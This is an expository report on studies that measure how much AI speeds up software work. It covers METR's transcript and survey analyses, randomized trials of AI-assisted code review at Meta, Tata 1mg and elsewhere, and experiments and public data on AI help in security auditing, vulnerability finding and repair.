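Usage logs avoid recruitment problems because they record work that people were doing anyway. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in one month. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. To estimate the time the staff spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time spent gave a time-savings factor of between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the person.

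METR regards these factors as soft upper bounds. It could compare the language model's time estimates with human ones in only 34 cases, and the model's were longer in most of them. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

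Logs also include work that people would never have done by hand. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where AI saves far more time than the result is worth. Without AI, one staff member in METR's sample would have skipped about half the labelled work. The research group Epoch AI treats its log-based estimate as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

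Even if the time saved on logged tasks is measured accurately, the overall gain can be small. In an example from METR, AI cuts the time for a task by 80%, so people do it five times as fast. If such tasks have a weight of 0.11 in total output, a standard economic approximation puts the overall gain at 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%. METR suspects that even this is too high, because people use AI for the tasks it does well.

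In the transcripts, the staff member with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR suggests its trials may have understated uplift by having developers work on one task at a time. It recommends letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks that agents can divide up.

For verification work, the biggest gap in chat logs is the checking done outside the chat. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. The logs would not show a scientist comparing an answer with the original paper or repeating a measurement in the laboratory.

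Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about value directly. METR surveyed technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The survey included three questions about value. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median reported gain was smaller on all three value questions than on the question about speed.

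METR expected an even wider gap. It imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the academic works 3.9 times as fast overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). The value of the work may hardly change if nobody needed the website.

On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, although they were actually slower. People's answers can therefore agree with each other for a year and still be wrong. METR knows of no other study comparing a survey with a field experiment on the same people.

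Another reason to distrust the exact numbers is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier errors. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of employees' work less favorably than the employees do.

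### Trials of auditors and alignment researchers

Alignment researchers would be especially hard to study with METR's original method. Many use agents to program and would probably refuse to give them up. They also choose their own questions, so they could leave out of the study any experiment they would not want to code by hand. A fixed task would prevent this, but researchers would have to agree on what counts as a good result. That is much harder for a claim about a model's honesty than for the running time of a script.

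Inside AI companies, METR has had to use evidence that lacks a randomized comparison group. To assess how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, it spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

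Outside auditors would be easier to study than METR's volunteers in some respects. Clients choose the systems to be audited, so auditors could not keep jobs they would rather do with AI out of the study. An audit firm could also require its staff to work with or without AI as assigned, whereas the volunteers were free to leave. But a client might reasonably object if the auditor of its payment system had to work without a tool that could find more flaws.

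Unfinished work would also be harder to spot. An auditor given five days will usually deliver a report on the fifth day, with or without AI, but may have examined less of the code. Both groups would record the same hours even if AI doubled the number of defects found. Auditors who run several agents at once would raise the same accounting problem as METR's developers did. One remedy is to randomize whole weeks instead of single audits and count everything the auditor completes each week.

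Fixed tasks suit auditors better than they suit alignment researchers, because the organizers can choose code whose defects they already know. But an auditor can examine the same code only once, so a trial with a single piece of code must compare different people, who may vary widely in skill. Having each auditor examine two pieces of code, one with AI and one without, would control for much of that variation. The organizers would need two pieces of similar difficulty and would have to randomize which one came with AI and which came first. The order matters because an auditor who has just watched an AI find one kind of flaw may look for it unaided in the next piece.

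## Experiments on code review with AI help

In AI-assisted code review, a model usually reads a proposed change and writes comments on it. A human reviewer then decides which comments to pass on to the author and whether to approve the change. The main experiments that timed reviewers with this help used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now much less capable than newer models.

### What a reviewer does with an AI-written review

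A reviewer working alone reads the change, looks for problems and writes them up. Starting from an AI-written review changes each of these steps.

| Step | Where time can be saved | Where time can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Read each comment | The comment already explains the problem | Long or trivial comments take time to read |
| Find the code | The comment leads straight to a suspicious line | The reviewer hasn't yet read the code around that line |
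| Judge the comment | Confirming an error is often quicker than discovering it | Ruling out a plausible false alarm can be slow |
| Search for what the AI missed | The search can be shorter if the AI was thorough | A full search takes as long as before |

Whether AI saves time depends mostly on how much the reviewer still searches the code without it. Suppose a review takes 40 minutes without AI, nearly all of it spent searching. The AI leaves nine comments that take two minutes each to check, or 18 minutes in total. The reviewer saves time only if the remaining search takes less than 22 minutes. A reviewer who searches the whole change as carefully as before could need 58 minutes, while one who only checks the comments finishes in 18 but misses everything the AI missed.

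Reviewers may also shorten the search unintentionally through anchoring, the tendency to look where the AI pointed and search less elsewhere. Anchoring makes a review faster but less thorough.

### The 2024 experiment with GPT-4

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured both how long reviews took and what issues reviewers missed. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average. All but one were working professionally at the time. They reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list.

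The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs, at least one in each. Most concerned structure, documentation or inefficient code. The rest were functional bugs, such as using base 8 instead of base 16 to convert hexadecimal numbers. The researchers left out bugs that would crash the program, because those would be too easy to find.

There were three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the manual condition, developers had no AI review. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote in response to a one-sentence prompt. In the third, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatically generated. It stood in for a future tool that finds every issue.

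| | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

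On average, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Their final reviews averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for the manual reviews, but contained no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found by hand 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 1.6. GPT-4 therefore mostly added minor issues, which gave the author of the code more to read. The two raters often differed by a point, but they gave opposite ratings to only 5% of the issues.

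The evidence for anchoring is how few issues developers added to GPT-4's reviews, which already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. They reached 50%. Part of this large shortfall may have another cause, since the issues that GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people too.

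Developers who started from an AI review also commented on more of the same lines as each other. The 24 manual reviews covered 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 when developers started from GPT-4's review and 407 when they started from the complete one. A typical review covered about as many lines in every condition, so the lower totals reflect more overlap between reviewers. A team may assign two reviewers to critical code so that one can catch what the other misses, but the second probably adds less if both start from the same AI review.

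Neither kind of AI review saved time. On average, they took 14 and 15 minutes longer than manual review, although the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with the complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while those who wrote comments from scratch spent 12 minutes. Every comment was correct, but the developers could not know that without checking.

Still, the complete review could be well worth having. The programs contained four planted issues on average, so developers who had the complete review found about two more of them and spent about 15 more minutes, or 7.5 minutes per additional issue. Almost any functional bug takes longer than that to deal with if it escapes review. The GPT-4 review added about as much time but didn't help developers find more of the planted issues.

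Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to detect real effects. Their best estimate is that GPT-4's review made no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly half the odds to twice the odds. For a reviewer who finds 50% of the issues unaided, that interval corresponds to finding between 33% and 66% with GPT-4's review. The researchers also had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors.

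The GPT-4 condition is outdated because the model saw one program and a short prompt, whereas current review agents can search the whole project and run development tools before they comment. The complete review remains more relevant because it assumed a perfect tool. Its weakness is that the developers were new to that tool. After months of accurate comments, they might check less and finish sooner, which would be a gain until the tool made a serious mistake.

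Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments. This keeps their search independent but gives up any time the AI might have saved. Pointing reviewers to a problem isn't always harmful, however. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped them find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

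### Company trials at Meta and Tata 1mg

Meta built an AI tool for a later step in the review. When a human reviewer leaves a comment, the tool generates a patch, a small code change that addresses the comment. The patch is mainly for the code's author, who can accept it instead of writing the fix. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) reports two randomized trials from late 2024 that tested whether the tool slowed reviews. Both compared GPT-4o patches with no AI patches.

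In the first trial, reviewers saw the patch underneath their comment. Code changes spent 5.5% longer in review, counting both waiting and active reviewing. Reviewers also spent more time looking at each change (6.7% more according to the results table, 5.5% according to the text). Engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's patch before approving the change. Reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if nobody accepted or rejected them.

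Meta withdrew the tool and changed the display so that reviewers saw the patch collapsed but could open it, while authors saw it in full. In the second trial, time in review rose by 0.4% and viewing time by 1.2%, both easily explained by chance. Authors used the patches as often as before, for about 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change.

Both trials used the same model, so a better model cannot explain why the slowdown disappeared. The most likely reason is that reviewers no longer had an extra piece of code to check. However, the statistical evidence for a difference between the trials is weaker than the two headline figures suggest. Ranges calculated from the published p-values run from about a 0.6% to a 10% slowdown in the first trial, and from a 4% speedup to a 5% slowdown in the second. If both displays had the same true effect, chance would produce a gap this large about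 one time in seven. The engineers' accounts add support for the explanation that checking the extra code caused the slowdown.

Meta later replaced GPT-4o with two models trained on its own code, and authors' use of the patches rose to 16.1% and then 19.7% of such comments. Meta's monitoring found no new slowdown, although the company did not randomize these releases. Better models thus gave authors usable fixes more often, but reviewers' workload depended on the display. Maddila and colleagues did not count defects, so it is unclear whether the extra checking in the first trial caught any bad patches.

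*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports a large time saving from AI code review at Tata 1mg, an Indian healthcare company. For 30 days in 2024, the company had GPT-4o automatically review a third of its pull requests and split the rest into two control groups without AI. Average review time was 17% lower with AI than in one control group and 29% lower than in the other. But a few extremely long reviews dominated the averages, which were so noisy that the two control groups differed from each other by 16%. The medians are more persuasive, at 0.41 hours with AI and 0.76 and 0.78 hours without it.

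These are elapsed times, whereas Tufano and colleagues measured minutes of work. An AI that comments at once lets the author fix simple mistakes before a colleague is free to look, so a pull request can close sooner even if the colleague spends just as long reviewing it. Khare and colleagues also built the tool they were testing, left out the largest quarter of pull requests and did not count missed defects. Their result is decent evidence that small changes moved faster in 2024, but little evidence of how well anyone checked them.

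### What happens when reviewers think AI wrote the code

Reviewers may also behave differently when they believe the code itself came from an AI. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but some segments were labelled as coming from a fictional AI tool. The same segments appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so the code's quality could not explain any difference in how they were reviewed.

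Participants looked longer at labelled code, mainly when the code was complex. For one six-line segment, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. For a 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference for the shortest segments.

The eye tracker also recorded how far participants' eyes jumped between pauses. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took longer without being more thorough. That conclusion is open to doubt because in an earlier eye-tracking study, which they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score how many each participant found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra seconds were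 useful.

Besides naming the code's origin, the label highlighted the segment and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what the code did. Some of the extra time may therefore come from comparing the code with the prompt, not from distrust of AI. Twenty of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

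A larger experiment found that such a label had no detectable effect on reviewers' ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments they left. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each. The researchers randomly chose whether the message accompanying each piece said that its author had used AI or had not. Engineers did rate the same code lower when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

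Both results can be right, because Butler and colleagues did not measure time, and reviewers might look longer at AI-written code but still reach the same verdict. But the Microsoft label was also less conspicuous, and nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the label may have mattered less to them.

### Whether newer models change the result

As of early December 2026, no published randomized trial appears to have given human reviewers a current review agent and measured both their working time and the defects they miss. Researchers are still calling for studies that would cover parts of this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asks for controlled studies of automation bias, or overreliance on a machine's output, among people who review AI-written code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known defects in realistic pull requests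 to see which AI reviewers find them.

The largest study of newer tools is observational. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, up to February 2026. It compared three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, with early AI reviewers that only commented on code, and with agents that can also look up context and run tools.

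The researchers grouped the projects by how they had adopted AI. In projects that adopted it gradually, review time fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code before AI to 6.0 with agents. In those that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on the early AI reviewers showed no significant change. In the first two groups, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents were also faster than human-only reviews from the same period.

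Dividing by the size of the change can exaggerate the gain. A 100-line change that takes one day works out to 10 days per thousand lines, while a 500-line change that takes two days works out to 4. In the same two groups that became faster, reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, so some of the improvement may reflect bigger pull requests. These are again elapsed days, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading code. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that keeping up with pull requests was no easier for those who used AI for review.

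Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality, but their measure of quality is indirect. They counted warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or long delays. At least one appeared in 69–76% of reviews by people alone and in 78–94% of those involving AI. The main cause was a rule that flags a pull request when one reviewer handles at least half of its author's work. A project that sends every change to the same AI account triggers this rule regardless of how well the AI finds errors.

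Their description of how people work with agents is more troubling. In 75–95% of the reviews that agents started or shared, the agents inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One such reply read "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. That reviewer certainly saved time, but may have done so by not searching for defects at all.

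People may also check less as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The paper attributes the shift to habit and growing workload. Reviewers might instead have learned which agent-written changes they could trust. Only a count of the defects that got past review would distinguish these explanations.

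Newer models can improve code by reviewing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which involved no human reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs drafted by GPT-5.5, and the share of tasks solved correctly rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs instead, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8% because the review led to changes that broke working code. GPT-4's failure to find most of the planted issues in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what an AI reviewer can find today. But even a strong model can give harmful advice that somebody has to catch.

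*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects have no recorded human participation, though a maintainer may read a change without commenting. *The End of Code Review* argues that routine changes can go without human review. It would keep human oversight for major design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agent has never seen.

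A trial with current agents would be most useful for those changes. It could randomly assign reviewers to work alone, to see the agent's comments from the start, or to see them only after finishing their own search. If anchoring persists with better models, the third group should find more of the serious defects that the agent missed than the second group does. The extra minutes the third group needs would then be the time that an independent check adds to a review.

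## Security review and vulnerability auditing with AI help

A security audit has four stages: understanding what the program does, finding possible vulnerabilities, confirming which are real, and fixing them. AI can speed up one stage while adding work to the next, so saving time at one stage may not shorten the whole audit.

Suppose an audit takes 40 hours: 16 for understanding the program, 12 for searching, 6 for confirming and 6 for fixing. If AI halves the search time, the total falls to 34 hours. If it also doubles the number of suspected flaws, confirming them takes 12 hours instead of 6 and the total returns to 40. The benefit to the client then depends on how many of the extra suspected flaws are real.

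### Understanding the program

Auditors often have only a compiled program, without its source code or documentation, and must work out how it functions, which is called reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (NDSS security conference, 2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues tested whether AI helps. They recorded 24 novices and 24 experts for a total of 109 hours.

Each participant analysed two programs of fewer than 500 lines, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The AI could summarise a function, suggest clearer names or list possible vulnerabilities. GPT-4o was the default model, but participants could choose others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could read the code but not run it. When they felt they understood a program, they wrote an explanation of it, which two researchers scored out of eight.

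The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent, which can rank a quick partial answer above a slow complete one. For example, three points in 30 minutes (0.10 points per minute) ranks above six points in 75 minutes (0.08). This is a drawback for auditing, because the part left out may contain the flaw.

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. The paper also gives an unaided rate of 0.06 for novices, which would make the gain much smaller. The 0.06 rate probably includes the sessions with AI, because the scores printed alongside it match the averages over all sessions.

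Experts gained very little, and chance could explain the difference, although with only 24 experts the study could easily have missed a moderate gain. AI mainly changed where they spent their time. Experts with AI were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two functions written specially for the program. Auditors can expect to meet both kinds of code, but nobody else has already examined the custom code. Many experts also rated the AI features as useful although their performance had barely changed, much as the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster.

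Counting output would have been misleading. Participants add names, comments and other labels to a program as they work out what it does, and with AI the average number of labels rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. By that count, experts became over 50% more productive. But while participants who wrote more labels themselves tended to understand the program better, the number of AI-written labels was not linked to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes analysts commit to a theory of what the code does. Another possible explanation is that people who already understand a program find more to label.

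The ten best performers with AI asked an average of 1.7 questions per function, while the ten worst asked 3.4. Nine of the best ten usually asked all their questions on their first visit to a function. This suggests that it helps to use AI for a first impression and then read the code, although stronger analysts may simply have needed fewer answers.

### Newer models working alone

In October 2026, several members of the same team published *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), in which nine AI models analysed the same two programs without human help. The researchers ran each model five times per program and scored its explanations on seven points from the earlier study. They compared the models with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program.

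| | First program, points out of 7 | Second program, points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The top humans averaged 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. The three best models took about 11 minutes on each.

In the earlier study, Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts. A small study can miss a large difference, so this result doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The test assumes that the model is worse by at least the margin, and the model passes only if the data rule that out.

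The margin was one point, so a model passed if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference between its average score and the humans' (model minus human) was above −1. On the second program, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.07 as a group and the humans averaged 5.50. The difference was −0.43 with a lower limit of −0.92, and the group narrowly passed. On the first program, the difference was −1.50 with a lower limit of −2.21, and the group failed.

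Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the group's average. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each passed on both programs when tested separately. For GPT-5.5 Pro on the first program, the published averages and standard deviations give a lower limit of about −0.3, far from the margin.

Passing shows that a model's average is less than one point below that of the top humans, which can still be a serious gap in auditing. The scoring gives one point for noticing that the first program encrypts its data and one for noticing a weakness in how it does so. A model that always missed the weakness but earned every other point would average 6.0, which is 0.7 below the top humans and within the margin. An auditor who missed that weakness would have failed at the main task. A test for audits should require the model to find the serious flaws, whatever else it gets right.

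Doria and colleagues also cannot rule out that some models had seen the programs' source code in training, because it was already public. The grader was another AI model, which agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of a sample of judgements. The programs were also very small. The strong models rarely reread a function. On the first program, 8% of their function views were repeats, compared with 86% for the humans. This approach works if the whole program fits into the text a model can process at once. Among 4,000 real programs, even a limit of a million tokens (word fragments) was too small for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications.

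The models worked alone, so the comparison doesn't measure how much faster a person becomes with AI. On the second program, a model answers about 36 minutes sooner than a top analyst, so a person who needs longer than that to check the answer would save no time. Weaker models' answers need some checking, because in 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model had barely looked at the code but still wrote a full explanation.

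### Finding candidate flaws

Listing possible vulnerabilities was the least successful use of AI in the 2026 reverse-engineering experiment. Participants who used this feature more tended to score lower, though this may be because they turned to it when stuck. The feature misled three participants into reporting a memory flaw that did not exist, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions involved. Reports containing errors were equally common with and without AI, at ten each, but only AI users reported a nonexistent flaw.

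AI systems have become far better at this stage of the work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *SoK* (2026) with researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They concluded that by August 2025 AI agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human help, while raising about as few false alarms as experts.

It is harder to measure how much AI speeds up the search, because most of the evidence is total counts of flaws found. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The comparison isn't controlled, since Mozilla may also have searched more code or spent more on computing. *Anthropic's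 Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) disputes the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

Public records show the same growth on a larger scale. The CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 a year earlier. Only 2.4–2.8% of records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because most records list no tool.

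The number of flaws found per year can rise without each person finding them faster. The number of records that credit a finder rose 2.1-fold and the number of different finders rose 2.6-fold, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer records. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. If AI lets beginners find their first flaw, it could raise the total while lowering the average, even if experienced finders also became faster. This would fit the large gain for novices in the reverse-engineering experiment, but the records don't show who used AI. They also don't show how many flaws everyone missed, which has to be estimated with the methods in "How to count the errors that slip through, and what has been found".

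### What a false alarm costs

Someone has to read each report of a possible flaw and decide whether it is real. If every report takes the same time, the cost of finding one real flaw in the pile is:

**hours per confirmed flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are real**

At half an hour per report, the cost changes as follows:

| Share of reports that are real | Reports read per real flaw | Time per real flaw |
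|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 hours |
| 50% | 2 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1.1 | 33 minutes |
| 97% | 1.03 | 31 minutes |

Most of the benefit comes from removing the worst reports. Raising the share of reports that describe real flaws from 5% to 50% saves nine hours per real flaw, while raising it from 50% to 97% saves about half an hour.

The calculation underestimates the time spent on reports from unreliable tools if false alarms take longer to judge than real flaws. A real flaw often comes with a demonstration that a maintainer can repeat, whereas ruling out a plausible but false report may mean tracing every route through the code. Suppose a real flaw takes half an hour to confirm and a false alarm takes an hour to dismiss. If 5% of reports are real, there are 19 false alarms for each real flaw, so maintainers spend 0.5 + 19 = 19.5 hours per real flaw. If 50% are real, they spend 1.5 hours.

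Maintainers report shares of valid reports close to both the lowest and the highest in the table. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the security reports that the data-transfer tool curl received in 2025 were valid. By October 2026, curl's maintainer, who had complained about worthless AI reports a year earlier, described a high volume of good ones. That month, the maintainers of the cryptography library wolfSSL put their share at 97%. The projects differ in who reports to them and how carefully those people check first, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't reflect improvement in AI alone.

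By May 2026, outside security firms had also assessed 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them, or about 1,590. If each assessment took half an hour, the firms would have spent about 33 minutes per real flaw. But the model had produced 23,019 findings in open-source projects by then. If the firms checked the most serious or most convincing ones first, the share of real flaws among the rest could be much lower.

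Checking reports before sending them saves maintainers work but shifts it to the people who check, so a study that timed only the maintainers would miss it. Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard of disclosed flaws that human review limits how fast it can report what its models find. The security firm VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings about five months after the launch of Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners access to Mythos Preview. Only 2,736 of them, or 10.5%, had reached the public ledger. At half an hour each, reviewing the other 23,417 would take one person almost six years of full-time work.

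Another option is to require people who report a flaw to prove that it is real. Two bug bounty programs, which pay people for finding flaws, have adopted such a rule, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of its effect.

Better reports also create more repair work. A hundred reports take 50 hours to read whether 5 or 90 of them describe real flaws. If each repair takes four hours, 5 flaws need 20 hours of repairs and 90 need 360. The batch with 90 is far more useful, but a team with only 20 hours for repairs will leave 85 known flaws unfixed.

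### Writing and choosing fixes

A programmer who fixes a vulnerability often has to use security functions, which are ready-made code for tasks such as encrypting a connection or checking who is logged in. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI affects this work by giving 44 professional developers two Java programming tasks. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without AI.

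| | Without AI | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler task: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Simpler task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Harder task: working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Harder task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, either task | none | none |

This is one of the clearest gains in speed and functionality in any experiment on security work. But every working program had at least one security problem, with or without AI, and Copilot made no significant difference to which problems appeared. Although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, only two deliberately raised it with Copilot in their own words. Few recognised that their code was insecure. Eight said so after working without AI and three after working with it, a difference that may be due to chance.

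Copilot saved these developers a great deal of time in getting a program to work, but the code still needed security repairs, and the experiment doesn't show how long those would have taken. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened the saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. On the simpler task, it corrected 13 of 14 insecure connection settings and 42% of the cases in which the program failed to check that it had reached the right server. It fixed almost nothing on the harder task. A newer model might correct more, but someone would still have to think to ask for the review.

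Repair tools can also offer several patches and leave the choice to a person. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers’ Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied how people choose. Their experiment had 125 participants (111 master's students and 14 professionals), and the analysis used 93 valid responses. Participants saw four real vulnerabilities with two patches for each and picked the patch they thought was better. The researchers then told them that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI had written both, and let them change their choices.

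Participants switched patches in 17% of cases when told that their choice came from an AI, and in 6% when told that it came from a human. Professionals switched twice in 28 decisions under each label, but that is too few decisions to rule out a bias. More than 70% of the participants' explanations did not mention the patch's origin. In the Microsoft experiment on code review, by contrast, an AI label had no detectable effect on engineers' ratings.

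The experiment measured preference and provides little evidence about speed or accuracy. All eight patches passed the tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each one fixed the flaw, so nobody could choose a wrong one. To measure whether people catch bad repairs, Iannone and colleagues would have needed to include some patches that only appeared to work.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental design in which participants repair vulnerable programs with or without AI. They can run visible functional tests as often as they like. After they submit, the researchers also run hidden security tests. A patch that passes the visible tests but fails any security test counts as a fake fix. The researchers expect AI to make repairs faster but produce more fake fixes.

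Only a pilot has been published so far, with eight PhD students, a small model (GPT-4o mini) and 16 attempts in each condition. Repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without. There were no fake fixes with AI and two without, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If AI made no difference, both fake fixes would still fall in the condition without AI about one time in four. The 20-minute limit cut off many attempts in both conditions, which makes the average times hard to interpret. The main study is planned for 60 freelance developers with a 30-minute limit, and no results appear to be available as of early December 2026.

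Some AI systems now write and test repairs without a person. Lbath and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its Defense Factory, a repair service for partners, rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. The low rate is encouraging, but a company rolls back a fix only after noticing a problem, so a fake fix that causes no visible trouble would stay in place and count as a success.

### More flaws found than fixed

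Anthropic's public ledger gives the most detailed view of what happens after AI finds flaws in other people's software. A message on Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the figures for 22 May, and the dashboard gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
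| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and fixed about 23. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many duplicates and some withdrawn findings in November, so the figures slightly understate the growth in reports.

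About five months after Project Glasswing began, VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 2,096 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 9% of the reported flaws had been fixed, which is between Anthropic's figures for May and November. These counts may miss some repairs because Anthropic can list only the fixes it knows of.

Even a correct count of fixes can give AI too much credit. In an earlier look at the ledger, VulnCheck found several patches that were apparently released before Anthropic reported the flaws they fixed. The maintainers may have found those flaws independently, or other researchers may have reported them first. Schneier complains that Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to make sense of its data.

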